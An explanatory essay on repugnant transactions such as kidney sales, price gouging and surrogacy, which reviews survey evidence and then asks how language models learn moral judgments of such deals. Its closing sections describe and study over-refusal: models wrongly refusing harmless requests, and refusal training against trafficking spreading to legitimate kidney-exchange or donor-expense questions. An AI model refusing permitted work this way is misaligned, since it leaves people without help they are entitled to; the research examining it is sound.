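# How language models judge repugnant transactions

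## What a repugnant transaction is

A repugnant transaction is a deal that its participants want and that other people, who have no part in it, want to prevent on moral grounds. The standard example is the sale of a kidney. A man whose kidneys have failed wants to buy one from a woman who has two healthy kidneys and can stay healthy with one. She is willing to sell, but a third person, who knows neither of them and would not be affected by the operation, wants the law to stop the sale. Nearly every country bans such sales, but the trade continues. The ethics paper *Ending the organ trade* cites a BBC inquiry that found British citizens buying kidneys in Pakistan for $50,000 to $60,000.

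The economist Alvin Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for work on market design, has written about repugnant transactions for two decades. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) describes markets with "willing suppliers and demanders" in which other people's aversion constrains or even prevents the trade. In the 2026 podcast episode *Morality, money and markets*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Roth described a repugnant transaction as one that some people want to engage in and others think they shouldn't be allowed to, for reasons they express in moral terms.

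A transaction is repugnant if the parties are willing, outsiders disapprove, and those outsiders want to prevent it. Murder for hire doesn't qualify because the victim hasn't agreed to it. Buying a salad doesn't qualify because outsiders don't disapprove. Many people disapprove of how their neighbours spend money but don't want a law against it, so that spending doesn't qualify either. Roth admits that "repugnance" is often too strong a word, since objectors find some of his cases merely distasteful, undignified or unprofessional. He claims that objections, strong or mild, limit which markets can exist as firmly as technology does.

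### Gifts, swaps and sales

The third person in the kidney case would probably applaud if the woman gave her kidney away. Pope John Paul II took this position. He considered organ donation particularly praiseworthy, but told transplant surgeons in 2000 that treating organs as items of trade was morally unacceptable. Roth finds the same pattern outside medicine. People admire a loan, an adoption or an act of love when it is free, and many of them think worse of it when there is a fee. When Roth wrote, California and Massachusetts let a woman sell her eggs for fertilization and donate them for research, but not sell them for research.

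Kidney exchange shows how much the repugnance of a transaction can depend on whether money is involved. Suppose a wife wants to give a kidney to her husband and a man wants to give one to his sister, but neither pair has matching blood types. The wife can give her kidney to the sister, and the man can give his to the husband. Surgeons prefer to do both transplants at the same time, because a donor whose own patient has already received a kidney might back out, and nobody can lawfully write a contract for a kidney. A donor with no particular recipient in mind can avoid this problem by starting a chain, in which every pair receives a kidney before it gives one. If the chain breaks, the next pair is disappointed but still has its kidney to trade. About 500 such donors come forward in the United States each year, and by Roth's estimate on the SIEPR podcast they account for nearly half of the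 country's 1,500 or so annual exchange transplants.

This is a trade by any ordinary standard, since each pair gives up a kidney to get one back. For a while it seemed that this might be illegal, because the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids the transfer of an organ for "valuable consideration", and a kidney received in return could count as that. In February 2007 the Senate passed a clarifying bill by unanimous consent, and in March the House passed its own version by 422 votes to 0 (Congressional Research Service, 2007). In December the *Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act* (2007) added one sentence to the ban that exempted paired donation, but payment in cash remained a crime.

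People may accept kidney swaps but not sales for two reasons. A kidney is useful as payment only to someone with a patient to save, so a swap cannot tempt a person who is simply poor, and each donor is still acting for someone they love. People who object to sales on grounds of dignity have a harder time explaining the difference. Reese and Pies (2023) argue in *The Morality of Kidney Sales* that no compelling notion of dignity makes it permissible to donate a kidney but impermissible to sell one. Even if they are right, people still distinguish between gifts and sales in what they will accept, and anyone designing a transplant system has to work with that.

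### Objections to the price

*The Morality of Market Exchanges* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2026) distinguishes exchanges that people object to because of what changes hands, such as paid organ donation and surrogacy, from those they object to only because of the price, such as price gouging in an emergency. A shop that sells bottled water after a hurricane at last week's price helps its neighbours. If the owner triples the price, many of those neighbours want the authorities to step in, even though every customer who pays would still rather have the water than the money.

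This feeling is old. The Faculty Lounge's *Elias, Lacetera, and Macis on Price Surges and Economic Trade-offs* (2025) excerpts an earlier paper by the same three economists, with examples ranging from historical riots over the price of staple foods to outrage at ride-hailing companies that raise fares in extreme weather. People demand a "just price", but economists argue that high prices are useful when goods are scarce because they give suppliers a reason to bring more and determine who gets the existing supply. The problem is that who gets it then depends partly on wealth.

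Going back to last week's price settles the argument over the water, but no price above zero will satisfy someone who thinks kidneys should not be for sale. A remedy for one kind of objection may therefore be useless for the other, though some remedies combine elements of both. Elias and colleagues point to institutions that separate compensation from allocation. One proposal on Roth's list would make one government agency the only legal buyer of kidneys. The agency could pay donors and still allocate the organs by medical need.

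Elias and his co-authors use "repugnant" only for trades such as organ sales. Roth also includes price gouging and ticket scalping. His broader usage is more convenient because all these cases involve two willing parties and an outsider who wants to stop them.

### What repugnance is not

Disgust is different from repugnance. In an interview with Thought Economics, Roth gives the example of a drink made from someone else's saliva. No restaurant offers it because no customer would order it, so there are no sales to forbid. Similarly, Roth (2006) remarks in the working-paper version of his essay that the common aversion to eating cockroaches has led to no law, since the aversion alone reduces demand to zero.

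Horse meat is another matter. In 1998 Californians voted by 60 percent to 40 to outlaw its sale for human consumption. The measure had nothing to do with food safety, and it left people free to kill horses and, apparently, to sell the meat as pet food. Voters needed a law because some of their neighbours, many from places where people eat horse with pleasure, would have bought it. A Californian who declines a horse steak has a private distaste; one who votes to take it off the menu for everybody finds the transaction repugnant. (The law names restaurants, but Roth doubts that its supporters were content with horse at the family barbecue. Restaurants are easier to police.)

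Harm to outsiders is a poor predictor of repugnance. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let companies trade the right to pollute. People who live downwind of the buyer are not party to the trade, but the change caused relatively little public controversy. A year later, the World Bank issued a memo signed by its chief economist, Lawrence Summers, suggesting that it would be efficient to locate polluting industries in low-income countries. The memo caused a public outcry, although both ideas move pollution from one place to another. Conversely, opponents of same-sex marriage object to it even though, as Roth points out, they do not expect the marriage of two strangers to injure them directly.

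The purest example in Roth's essay is dwarf tossing, a bar entertainment in which a large person pays to throw a small one. After several French towns banned it, a man who made his living from it sued. He won at first but lost on appeal in 1995, then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The committee sided with France, ruling that the ban protected public order and human dignity. Roth reads this as a finding that the act was so repugnant that it damaged dignity as a public good. The same reasoning could turn almost any strong disapproval into a harm, so anyone who wants to distinguish repugnance from harm needs evidence of injury beyond people being appalled.

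A transaction can also be illegal even if few people find it repugnant. Until 2026, German law let a living donor give a kidney only to a relative, a spouse or someone else evidently close. The rule was meant to prevent payment, but it also blocked almost all kidney exchange, where donor and recipient are usually strangers. Some Germans did object to exchange itself. After a German and a Swiss pair swapped kidneys in Switzerland in 1999, German news media denounced the German surgeon as an organ trafficker. Still, Roth and his colleagues found that a large majority of Germans favoured making exchange legal. The Bundestag did so on 26 March 2026, according to the Max Planck Institute for Behavioral Economics' *Germany legalizes kidney exchange* (2026), though the system may take up to three years to start. The new act, *Drittes Gesetz zur Änderung des Transplantationsgesetzes* (2026), keeps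 the prohibition on organ trading. Before any living donor gives up an organ, a commission must state whether there are signs that the consent is not voluntary or that the organ is being sold.

### Change over time and between countries

Lending at interest was once widely repugnant and in most places no longer is, although common readings of Islamic law still prohibit it. Max Weber, whom Roth quotes in the working paper, thought the history did not fit the idea that people dropped the objection when their economies came to need credit. Florence in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries was the money market of the great powers, yet moral opinion there at best tolerated the pursuit of profit. In Benjamin Franklin's Pennsylvania, where a shortage of money threatened to push business back into barter, people treated the pursuit of profit as a duty.

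Indentured servitude, by contrast, became less acceptable. People entered it voluntarily for a fixed number of years and could not then withdraw. Many Europeans paid for their passage to America this way. Courts have read the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 as covering such contracts, so Americans can no longer sell themselves into service, even voluntarily. Both changes affected bankruptcy law. Colonial courts could imprison an insolvent debtor or sentence him to servitude, and legislators softened these penalties as debt came to seem less shameful and servitude more so.

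In the early 1800s, many people found life insurance repugnant because it put a price on a life and looked like a bet on the date of death. Lawmakers partly addressed this worry by limiting who could benefit from a policy. Without such a limit, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911, the holder has a "sinister counter interest" in the insured person's death. Some unease remains. Insurers now lobby against investors who buy policies from terminally ill people, though Roth suspects that self-interest may be behind their moral objections.

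Countries with similar incomes and institutions also disagree in the same period. Roth chose prostitution, surrogacy and kidney exchange for a talk in Berlin because, of the three, Germany then allowed only prostitution, while the United States largely banned it and allowed the other two. A transaction is contested when informed people or whole legal systems keep disagreeing about it and nobody has clearly established that it causes harm.

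### Language models and three possible outcomes

Language models now write about these disputes too. In January 2026, Roth's blog post *Repugnance*, on Market Design, set the chapter by Elias, Lacetera and Macis beside an article on "repugnancy costs" that a language model from the company xAI had written for Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which may include both a sermon against usury and an advertisement for mortgages. Pretraining rewards the model for continuing either one convincingly, regardless of which is right. Developers then train the model further on example answers, ratings of its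 own answers and written principles. This later stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant that will answer a question about selling a kidney. Both stages may influence its answer.

Researchers can compare such answers with what people say. Suppose 70 percent of people in one country and 30 percent in another think paid surrogacy is wrong, and a model answers the same question many times on behalf of each country. If it condemns surrogacy in about 70 percent of its answers for the first country and 30 percent for the second, that is reproduction, because the model matches people in both level and variation. If the figures are 50 and 50, that is flattening, because the difference between the countries shrinks, in this case to zero. If they are 95 and 90, that is exaggeration, which means condemning a practice more strongly, or more uniformly, than the people the model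 is compared with. This is also flattening, because the gap shrinks from 40 points to 5. A study that reports only the overall average would miss the error in the 50 and 50 case, because the average of the two countries is also 50.

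## What people object to, and how much they differ

Those surrogacy percentages were hypothetical, but judging a real model requires real ones, and economists and psychologists have collected many. Some researchers asked people how repugnant a deal is, while others asked whether society should prevent it or whether the law should allow it. Someone can find brothels distasteful and still vote to keep them legal, so a model's answers should be compared with people's answers to the same question.

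### Which deals, and on what grounds

*What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?* (Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig, 2021) is the widest of these surveys, covering 51 transactions. In two online studies, 1,554 respondents in the United Kingdom judged how repugnant the transactions were and scored them on 21 other characteristics, such as whether they made the respondent angry, harmed society or left someone open to exploitation.

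The three transactions that drew the strongest disapproval were selling the right to hunt endangered animals, selling brides and selling votes. Lending at interest and life insurance, which earlier generations condemned, ranked near the bottom. At least two of the top three are hard to call contested, because a bride may never have consented to her own sale and a market in votes damages an institution that everybody else depends on. A researcher therefore can't tell from a high repugnance score whether a deal is contested or clearly harmful.

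Many of the 21 characteristics rose and fell together. A deal that disgusted people usually also angered them, lowered their sympathy for the participants and struck them as bad for society. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for such clusters and replaces each with a single score, reduced the 21 to five:

- moral outrage, the cluster just described;
- need for regulation, or how far people want rules for the trade;
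- incommensurability, the sense that money cannot express what the thing is worth (psychologists who study "taboo trade-offs", choices that set something sacred against money, work on the same reaction);
- exploitation of disadvantaged people;
- unknown risk, where sellers cannot foresee what they are letting themselves in for.

People can find two deals equally repugnant for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Ralph Hertwig suggests protecting vulnerable sellers where people mainly worry about exploitation, and explaining the risks where they mainly fear the unknown. A model that condemned the same deals as people do, but for the wrong reasons, would score well on a simple comparison of ratings and still give poor advice.

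The ratings were highly consistent across the two samples, both of which were British. This is good evidence that the British ranking is stable, but it is no evidence of how people elsewhere would rank the same transactions. The ranking also differs from British law. Respondents found carbon emissions trading highly repugnant, although it is legal. The American experience of 1990 suggests that such schemes can start without much protest. A survey can bring out objections that few people would have raised unprompted.

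*Who finds what repugnant and why?*, a conference summary of the same research by Leuker and colleagues, reports that respondents disapproved more across the whole set of transactions if they were religious, politically conservative, inclined to judge acts by rules, or convinced that some goods are sacred. Respondents who valued market efficiency disapproved less.

### Paying for kidneys

An average rating cannot show whether people would change their minds if a deal did enough good. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) tested this for kidneys in *Paying for Kidneys?*, which surveyed 2,666 American residents. A survey firm matched the sample to the adult population by sex, age, race and education.

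Each respondent read about the kidney shortage and the ban on paying donors, and then about one alternative system, drawn at random from eight. In four of these systems, a public agency paid the donor and allocated the kidney by medical priority. In the other four, the patient paid the donor directly, under public supervision. The payment was $30,000 or $100,000, either in cash or as a benefit such as a tax credit or a tuition voucher.

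The respondent then chose five times between this system and the present one. In the first choice, the new system would produce about 19,000 transplants a year, which is no more than now and about half of what patients need. The number rose with each choice, up to 38,000, which would meet the whole need. Support for paying donors rose from 57 percent at 19,000 transplants to about 70 percent at 38,000.

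Few individual respondents followed that gentle slope. About 46 percent chose payment every time, even when it produced no extra transplants, and about 21 percent rejected it every time, even when it ended the shortage. Only about 18 percent began as opponents and switched once the gain was large enough. Nearly two in five of these switched at the first increase, while 15 percent of them held out until the system met the entire need. A further 4.5 percent switched from support to opposition as the gain grew, and 11 percent answered in no discernible pattern, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. A model that always expressed mild support, increasing slightly as more patients got kidneys, would match the average but misrepresent the two thirds of respondents whose answer never changed.

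Who paid had the largest effect on support. When a public agency paid, support ran from 64 percent with no extra transplants to 77 percent with the need fully met. When the patient paid, it ran from 49 to 63 percent. Elias and his co-authors estimate that meeting another ten percent of the need adds about 2.6 points of support. Making up for having the patient pay would therefore take a gain of about 57 percent of the need, but only about 50 percent is unmet. On these figures, patient payment could end the shortage and still be less popular than an agency scheme that produced no extra kidneys.

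Neither the amount nor the form of payment had a detectable effect on support. But cash raised moral concerns among the half of respondents whom the economists asked to rate their system on six principles, including dignity, exploitation and fairness. Concern about unfairness to other patients best explained the dislike of payment by patients. Adding the moral ratings to a statistical model of the votes raised the share of variation it explained from 5 to 30 percent. This is a correlation, and some people may have called a system undignified because they already opposed it.

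Because the votes were hypothetical, the economists also tested respondents with real money. They offered respondents an extra dollar for authorizing a one-dollar donation to a foundation that favours compensating donors. Among those who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4 percent accepted, compared with 42.9 percent of the others. Most of the firm opponents gave up a dollar to avoid supporting something they thought wrong, though more than half of the others also declined.

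An earlier experiment by the same team also found that people preferred payment by an agency to payment by patients, but it found less support for agency payment. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2016), in *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, recruited 2,918 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and described payments of $20,000. The median respondent would accept payment by an agency if it raised the kidney supply by about 6 percentage points, but would accept payment by patients only if it raised the supply by about 30 points. In the later survey, a clear majority accepted agency payment even with no increase in supply. The two studies used different samples, sums and wording. A model whose answers differ from one study's results by a few points may be closer to the other's, but a model that rates payment by patients as more acceptable than payment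 by an agency contradicts both.

People's views also depend on what they know. *Markets and Morals* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2015) cites research in which people became significantly more favourable to a regulated organ market after learning about the shortage and how prices might help. A language model's training data almost certainly included this information, so the fairest human comparison is with people who have read it too.

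### Who sells to whom

The kidney surveys did not specify the donor's income, but in real disputes the buyer is usually richer than the seller. Hild and Schmidhäuser (2026), in *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets*, tested whether that gap matters in itself. In late 2025 they recruited 1,073 people online, half in the United States and half in nine European countries. Each respondent read five short stories about repugnant transactions: a kidney sale, prostitution, paid surrogacy, a loan from a loan shark, and a trade in waste between countries. The sale of a coin collection served as a neutral comparison.

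Respondents read one of three randomly assigned versions, which differed only in the buyer's and seller's incomes. Both earned about $101,000, both earned about $33,000, or the buyer earned about $101,000 and the seller about $33,000. After each story, respondents answered the question "In your opinion, should society prevent this transaction?" The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

| Transaction | Both earn about $101,000 | Both earn about $33,000 | Buyer earns $101,000, seller $33,000 |
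|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney sale | 35.3 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Prostitution | 26.7 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Paid surrogacy | 21.2 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| Loan shark | 45.7 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| Waste trade | 48.2 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| All five | 35.4 | 38.6 | 42.7 |
| Coin collection | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.9 |

Across the five repugnant transactions, opposition was 7.3 points (about a fifth) higher when a richer person bought from a poorer one than when both were well off. When both were poor, it rose by only 3.2 points, so poverty alone explains less than half of the increase. The remaining 4.1 points are only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.046). For kidneys, most of the increase comes from the income gap between the parties, while for the loan shark nearly all of it appears even when both are poor. For surrogacy and waste, the separate effects of poverty and the income gap are too small to distinguish from chance.

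Until someone repeats the experiment, the main result of 7.3 points is a provisional target for a model, because an earlier pilot found no effect of inequality. Hild and Schmidhäuser ran that pilot in March 2025 with 718 Americans. They suspected that Americans mind inequality less, so they added a European sample in which they expected a larger effect. They also shortened the survey, discouraged people from switching browser tabs and recruited more respondents. In the final experiment, the effect was about 10 points among the Americans and 4.5 among the Europeans. The difference may be chance, but it doesn't fit their explanation for the pilot. Perhaps the effect appeared because respondents were more attentive the second time.

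#### The price

The second part of the experiment dealt only with the kidney sale and compared prices of $15,000 and $150,000. People could object that a very high price is coercive, because it tempts sellers into something they would otherwise refuse, or that a low price is exploitative, because the buyer gets a kidney cheaply from somebody who needs the money.

When a richer person bought a kidney from a poorer one, the low price raised opposition by 10.5 points, and this finding is well supported. Hild and Schmidhäuser report the reverse when buyer and seller were equally wealthy, with high prices raising opposition, but their evidence for this is thin. They call the increase weak in one place and write in another that the low price made no difference between equals. Respondents' guesses about the price in the original story follow the same pattern as the reversal, again with low statistical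 significance.

Other answers are consistent with a concern about exploitation. Respondents rated the unequal sale as more exploitative than the sale between two well-off people, by about a tenth of the scale. They rated a sale between two low-income people almost the same as one between two high-income people. Concern about exploitation may also help explain why the amount paid made no difference in the American kidney survey. If some respondents imagined a desperate donor and others a comfortable one, a higher payment could have reassured the first group and worried the second.

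Two of the pair's predictions failed. They expected less opposition when a poorer patient bought from a richer seller but didn't find it, possibly because respondents saw both versions side by side and wanted to be consistent. They also expected the income gap to matter less at higher incomes, but opposition was about the same when a buyer on $1 million a year bought from a seller on $100,000. Left-leaning respondents reacted less to the income gap than others did, despite their more egalitarian politics.

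#### The power to refuse

Income is a rough stand-in for whether the seller could have said no, which is harder to observe. Erkut and Kübler, in *Repugnant Transactions*, describe a laboratory experiment that varied this directly. One participant could offer another money to take over an unpleasant experience. The experience was either mild or more severe, and the second participant either had a real right to refuse or did not. Most people rejected the deal only when the experience was severe and the second participant could not refuse. People living in Germany showed the same pattern when they judged kidney sales.

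Erkut and Kübler also compared outsiders' judgments with those of the participants. Outsiders' judgments were similar to the vulnerable party's, while the person making the offer was more accepting. A real right to refuse lowered opposition in all three groups and removed most of the difference between them.

#### What people think others think

People also overestimate how much others disapprove. Hild and Schmidhäuser offered a bonus for guessing what share of respondents would want to prevent each transaction. Across all six stories, the average guess was 43.9 percent, and the true average was 33.4 percent. Respondents who wanted to prevent a transaction guessed that about 64 percent would agree with them, while those who would allow it guessed that about 34 percent would want to prevent it. People in Erkut and Kübler's German sample also believed that others judged these markets more harshly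 than they did themselves.

Researchers therefore need different human figures to compare with a model's answers to "Is this wrong?" and "What would most people say?" If a model answered the first question with people's guesses about their neighbours' views, it would be too severe by about ten points.

### Opinion and law across countries

The American and European respondents differed in which transactions they wanted to prevent, as well as in their response to inequality. The Europeans were about 14 points more likely to want to prevent the kidney sale and 10 points more likely to want to prevent surrogacy, but about 14 points less likely to want to prevent prostitution. If these differences are real, making judgments stricter or more lenient on every transaction could not reproduce them.

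Hild and Schmidhäuser warn against reading these gaps as differences between countries. The Europeans answered in English, not their native language, and may have missed nuances. Both samples came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and were younger, better educated and more often online than the general population. The researchers also chose countries with comparatively egalitarian traditions, to contrast with the United States, so the sample doesn't represent Europe. They use the European sample to check whether the inequality effect appears in a second population. A model shouldn't lose marks for failing to reproduce a 14-point gap that language may partly explain.

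For *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, Roth and Wang (2020) surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States about prostitution, surrogacy and global kidney exchange, which brings patients and donors from poorer countries into exchanges with pairs in richer ones. Of the three, Germany and Spain then allowed only prostitution, while the Philippines and the United States banned only prostitution. Majorities in all four countries wanted surrogacy and global kidney exchange to be legal, even though Germany and Spain banned both. Prostitution did not have majority support in all four.

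The other surveys found similar attitudes to surrogacy. No more than 30 percent of Hild and Schmidhäuser's European respondents wanted to prevent commercial surrogacy in any of the three income conditions. Erkut and Kübler's respondents in Germany found it ethically acceptable on average, although German law forbids it. A model that inferred German opinion on surrogacy from the law would therefore be wrong.

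Law and opinion are sometimes close. People tend to find prostitution easier to justify in countries where it is legal or regulated, though the correlation alone doesn't show whether the law shaped opinion or the reverse. Attitudes also vary considerably among the five Nordic countries, despite their similarities.

Much of what researchers know about opinion on prostitution comes from the World Values Survey, in which people rate it from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Because the question is about morality and not prohibition, it measures something slightly different from repugnance. Voxdash, a website that recalculates survey results, gives pooled figures for a round in the 1990s with more than 66,000 respondents. Some 57 percent chose 1, about 10 percent chose 5, and just over 3 percent chose 10. King's College London, in its own analysis of such questions, groups answers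 from 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and from 8 to 10 as "justifiable". By that grouping, about 72 percent of the pooled sample thought prostitution not justifiable, 7 percent thought it justifiable, and 21 percent were in between.

These figures are too old to serve as a target for a current model, and they combine countries whose answers differ. But they show how misleading an average can be. The mean answer is about 2.7, so a model that always answered 3 would come close to the mean, even though fewer than 7 percent of respondents gave that answer.

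### How life insurance became respectable

Opinion also changes with time, and life insurance is the best-studied example. In the early nineteenth century few Americans would buy it, even though insurers paid out as promised and had clean reputations. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* quotes one critic who asked, "Is it not turning a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction?" Religious traditionalists thought a family should trust in providence rather than a contract.

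The sociologist Viviana Zelizer used this history to examine how a society comes to put a price on something it holds sacred. In *Human Values and the Market* she traces the early resistance to life insurance largely to the objection that a policy put a price on a life. A widow who accepted a cheque seemed to be taking payment for her husband's death. Economic need alone cannot explain why attitudes changed, since families had needed the protection all along.

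Zelizer answers that the meaning of buying a policy changed. By the later nineteenth century, a good death included providing for one's family, and insurance was a way to do that. Prominent clergymen, including Henry Ward Beecher, endorsed it. In her account, the money took on some of death's sacredness rather than diminishing it, and the policy became almost a ritual for facing death.

The terms of life insurance were much the same before and after opinion of it changed. A company still took premiums and paid a fixed sum when somebody died. In the kidney and income experiments, researchers changed people's judgments by altering the terms of a deal or the parties to it, but here the judgment changed because people understood the same deal differently. The right level of disapproval for a model to express therefore changes over time. A model that condemned life insurance would be reproducing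 the opinion of 1820, and a survey of attitudes to surrogacy from the 1990s may be a poor guide to attitudes now.

### What a model has to get right

How often a model favours preventing a transaction is the easiest thing to check. A model answering as Hild and Schmidhäuser's respondents would should favour preventing a kidney sale between two well-off people about 35 percent of the time.

The spread of opinion is harder to reproduce than the majority view, because a model can know the majority view perfectly and still get the spread wrong. A model that always gave the majority's answer would allow the kidney sale in all three income conditions, for an opposition rate of zero, compared with 35, 37 and 45 percent among people. For the loan shark, human opposition rises from 46 to 54 percent, while the model's would jump from zero to 100. In both cases, the model's answers would leave out a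 large minority.

Whether a model responds to the terms of the deal needs a separate test. A researcher can take one story and change who pays, how much, or how the parties' incomes compare. Among people, support for a kidney sale falls by about 15 points when the patient pays instead of a public agency. Opposition rises by 9.5 points when the seller is poorer than a well-off buyer, and by about 10 more when the price in that unequal sale is low. Replacing cash with vouchers barely changes the vote. A model could match people's overall level of disapproval without responding to any of these changes, perhaps because it reacts to the words "selling a kidney" and ignores the rest of the story.

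## How a language model acquires these judgments

If a model reacts only to the words "selling a kidney", it learned that reaction at some point in training. Finding that point is easier if we separate three things a model may have: knowledge that a society objects to a deal, its own judgment of the deal when asked for one, and a tendency to refuse or warn when someone asks for help with the deal.

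### Knowledge, judgment and disposition

Suppose a woman in Mashhad, Iran, wants to sell a kidney to a stranger. According to *Kidneys for Sale*, a study of about seven years of the city's kidney trade, kidney markets are illegal everywhere except Iran. A user could describe her case to a model in three ways.

- "Is this sale legal, and what would most people abroad think of it?" This tests knowledge, and a researcher can check the answer against statutes and surveys.
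- "Is it wrong for her to sell?" This asks for a judgment.
- "I am the woman. Help me decide what price to ask." This tests disposition.

A model asked to help price a kidney could reply that the sale is legal in Iran and illegal elsewhere, that a healthy adult does nothing wrong by selling, and that it cannot help with the price. Another model could call the sale exploitative and then suggest a figure. A researcher who saw only the first model's refusal would probably conclude, wrongly, that it condemns kidney sales.

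There is experimental evidence that a model's judgment of a request can be separate from its disposition to refuse it, though the evidence concerns harm in general and not contested sales. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with activations at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting symbols later. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, the request's activation tended to fall among those of harmless requests at the earlier point and among those of refused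 requests at the later point.

The researchers then altered the activations directly (steering). When they pushed a harmless request towards the harmful cluster and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, its answer changed from no to yes. When they pushed it towards refusal, the model tended to refuse but generally still answered that the request was harmless. Zhao and colleagues used older Llama and Qwen models and sorted requests only into harmful and harmless. A contested sale fits neither group. A model could plausibly refuse to help with a kidney sale that it would call acceptable, but this has not been shown.

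A model's stated values can also differ from the actions it chooses. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the two across cultural and social scenarios. Agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.653. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### What the training text contains

Pretraining text about kidney sales includes statutes that forbid them, news reports of trafficking, religious teaching such as John Paul II's address to transplant surgeons, and campaigns for and against reform. It also includes professional papers that disagree about payment. Reese and Pies begin their case for payment by noting that 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and that about 9,000 of them died or became too sick for a transplant each year. They cite an estimate that payments of $15,000 to $30,000 would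 clear the waiting list within a few years. *Pecuniary and Non-Pecuniary Incentives to Increase the Rate of Organ Donations* argues that cash incentives should be illegal even if they produce more transplants, but that society should offer every living donor a non-cash reward. *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* explains that British donors must convince a surgeon that nobody is paying them beyond their expenses, then examines the arguments for payment.

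A model that learns to predict this text learns both the objections and the replies. Whether it also comes to favor one side probably depends on the proportion of each in its training data, and developers of commercial models rarely publish those figures.

The wording of the training text may matter as well as its arguments. *Pecuniary and Non-Pecuniary Incentives* warns that vocabulary "predetermines much of the discussion", so it uses "donors" and "sellers" as synonyms. Few writers do the same, and if supporters of payment more often write about compensating donors, and crime reporters about organ sellers, a model may judge the same deal differently depending on which words the user chooses. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test by describing the same sale to a model in each vocabulary.

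Buyers and sellers are the people least likely to have written any of this text. A poor seller in Mashhad is unlikely to publish an essay about her decision, and a buyer has good reason to keep quiet wherever the purchase is a crime. It is uncertain how much their absence matters. In Erkut and Kübler's experiment, only the person making the offer was more accepting than outsiders. If real sales are similar, the missing buyers would make the text harsher than the participants' own views, and the missing sellers would make less difference.

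People who see nothing wrong with a trade have little reason to write about its morality, so a model could overestimate how many people object. Survey respondents make the same error about their neighbours.

### How post-training shifts the result

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference optimization, raters compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Often a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' preferences and scores new answers in their place. Developers can also write principles and have a model rate answers against them.

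*Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' stances on contested topics, including abortion, through these stages. The example answers set the stances, and preference optimization on two popular collections of ratings then barely changed them with any of the three training algorithms tested. Those ratings were general-purpose, so ratings focused on abortion or kidney sales might change a model's stance more.

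A reward model also inherits leanings from the pretrained model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every item in their vocabulary as a possible reply to a prompt, then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring words. Existing reward models built on Meta's Llama differed in their values from those built on Google's Gemma. The team traced these differences to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to words. It found the same differences when it trained new reward models, controlling for the source and amount of rating data. The same ratings of answers about kidney sales could therefore produce a stricter reward model on one base model than on another.

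Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, found that the starting model has a similar influence on tact. They asked models what a speaker would say to a friend who has baked a bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained two starting models on two collections of ratings with two algorithms, in all eight combinations.

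The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Machine-generated ratings designed around truthfulness, honesty and following instructions moved models towards being informative, while human ratings that emphasized helpfulness and harmlessness led them to give more weight to kindness. But the two starting models never converged. Murthy and colleagues attribute much of this to the base model and its pretraining data. However, both starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, so some of the difference may come from that earlier post-training. That would fit the finding in *Value Drifts* that training on example answers sets a model's stance.

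A language model probably picks up the arguments about kidney sales, and some initial leaning, in pretraining. Training on example answers then probably largely determines what the assistant says when someone asks for its view, and training on ratings adjusts the result. The last two steps are inferences from experiments on abortion, single-word replies and cakes. None of the three teams tracked a judgment about a contested sale through training.

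### How a rule against trafficking can spread

To teach a model not to help organ traffickers, developers train it on requests for such help paired with refusals. Those requests also contain ordinary words, such as "donor", "hospital", "blood type" and "travel". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the effect of this harmless content. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the parts of harmful training requests that expressed harmful intent, and they call what remained "refusal triggers". In the models' activations, harmless requests that the models wrongly rejected lay closer to these triggers than harmless requests that they accepted.

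Suppose that in one training example, a user asks how to pressure a poor villager into giving up a kidney and arrange the operation abroad. Without the pressure, this is a request for help arranging a transplant abroad with a stranger's kidney. A married couple looking into a kidney exchange with a foreign pair would use many of the same words. So might a British donor who wants to claim travel expenses, as the law allows.

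*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the problem to an earlier stage, pretraining. It measures how much training on one prompt changes a model's response to another, and finds that pretraining leaves truly toxic prompts and merely toxic-looking ones too similar, so teaching the model to refuse one kind also affects its response to the other. Adding a training stage that separates the two kinds reduced wrongful refusals while preserving safety. The two explanations are compatible, since pretraining could make the requests similar and refusal training could then affect all of them.

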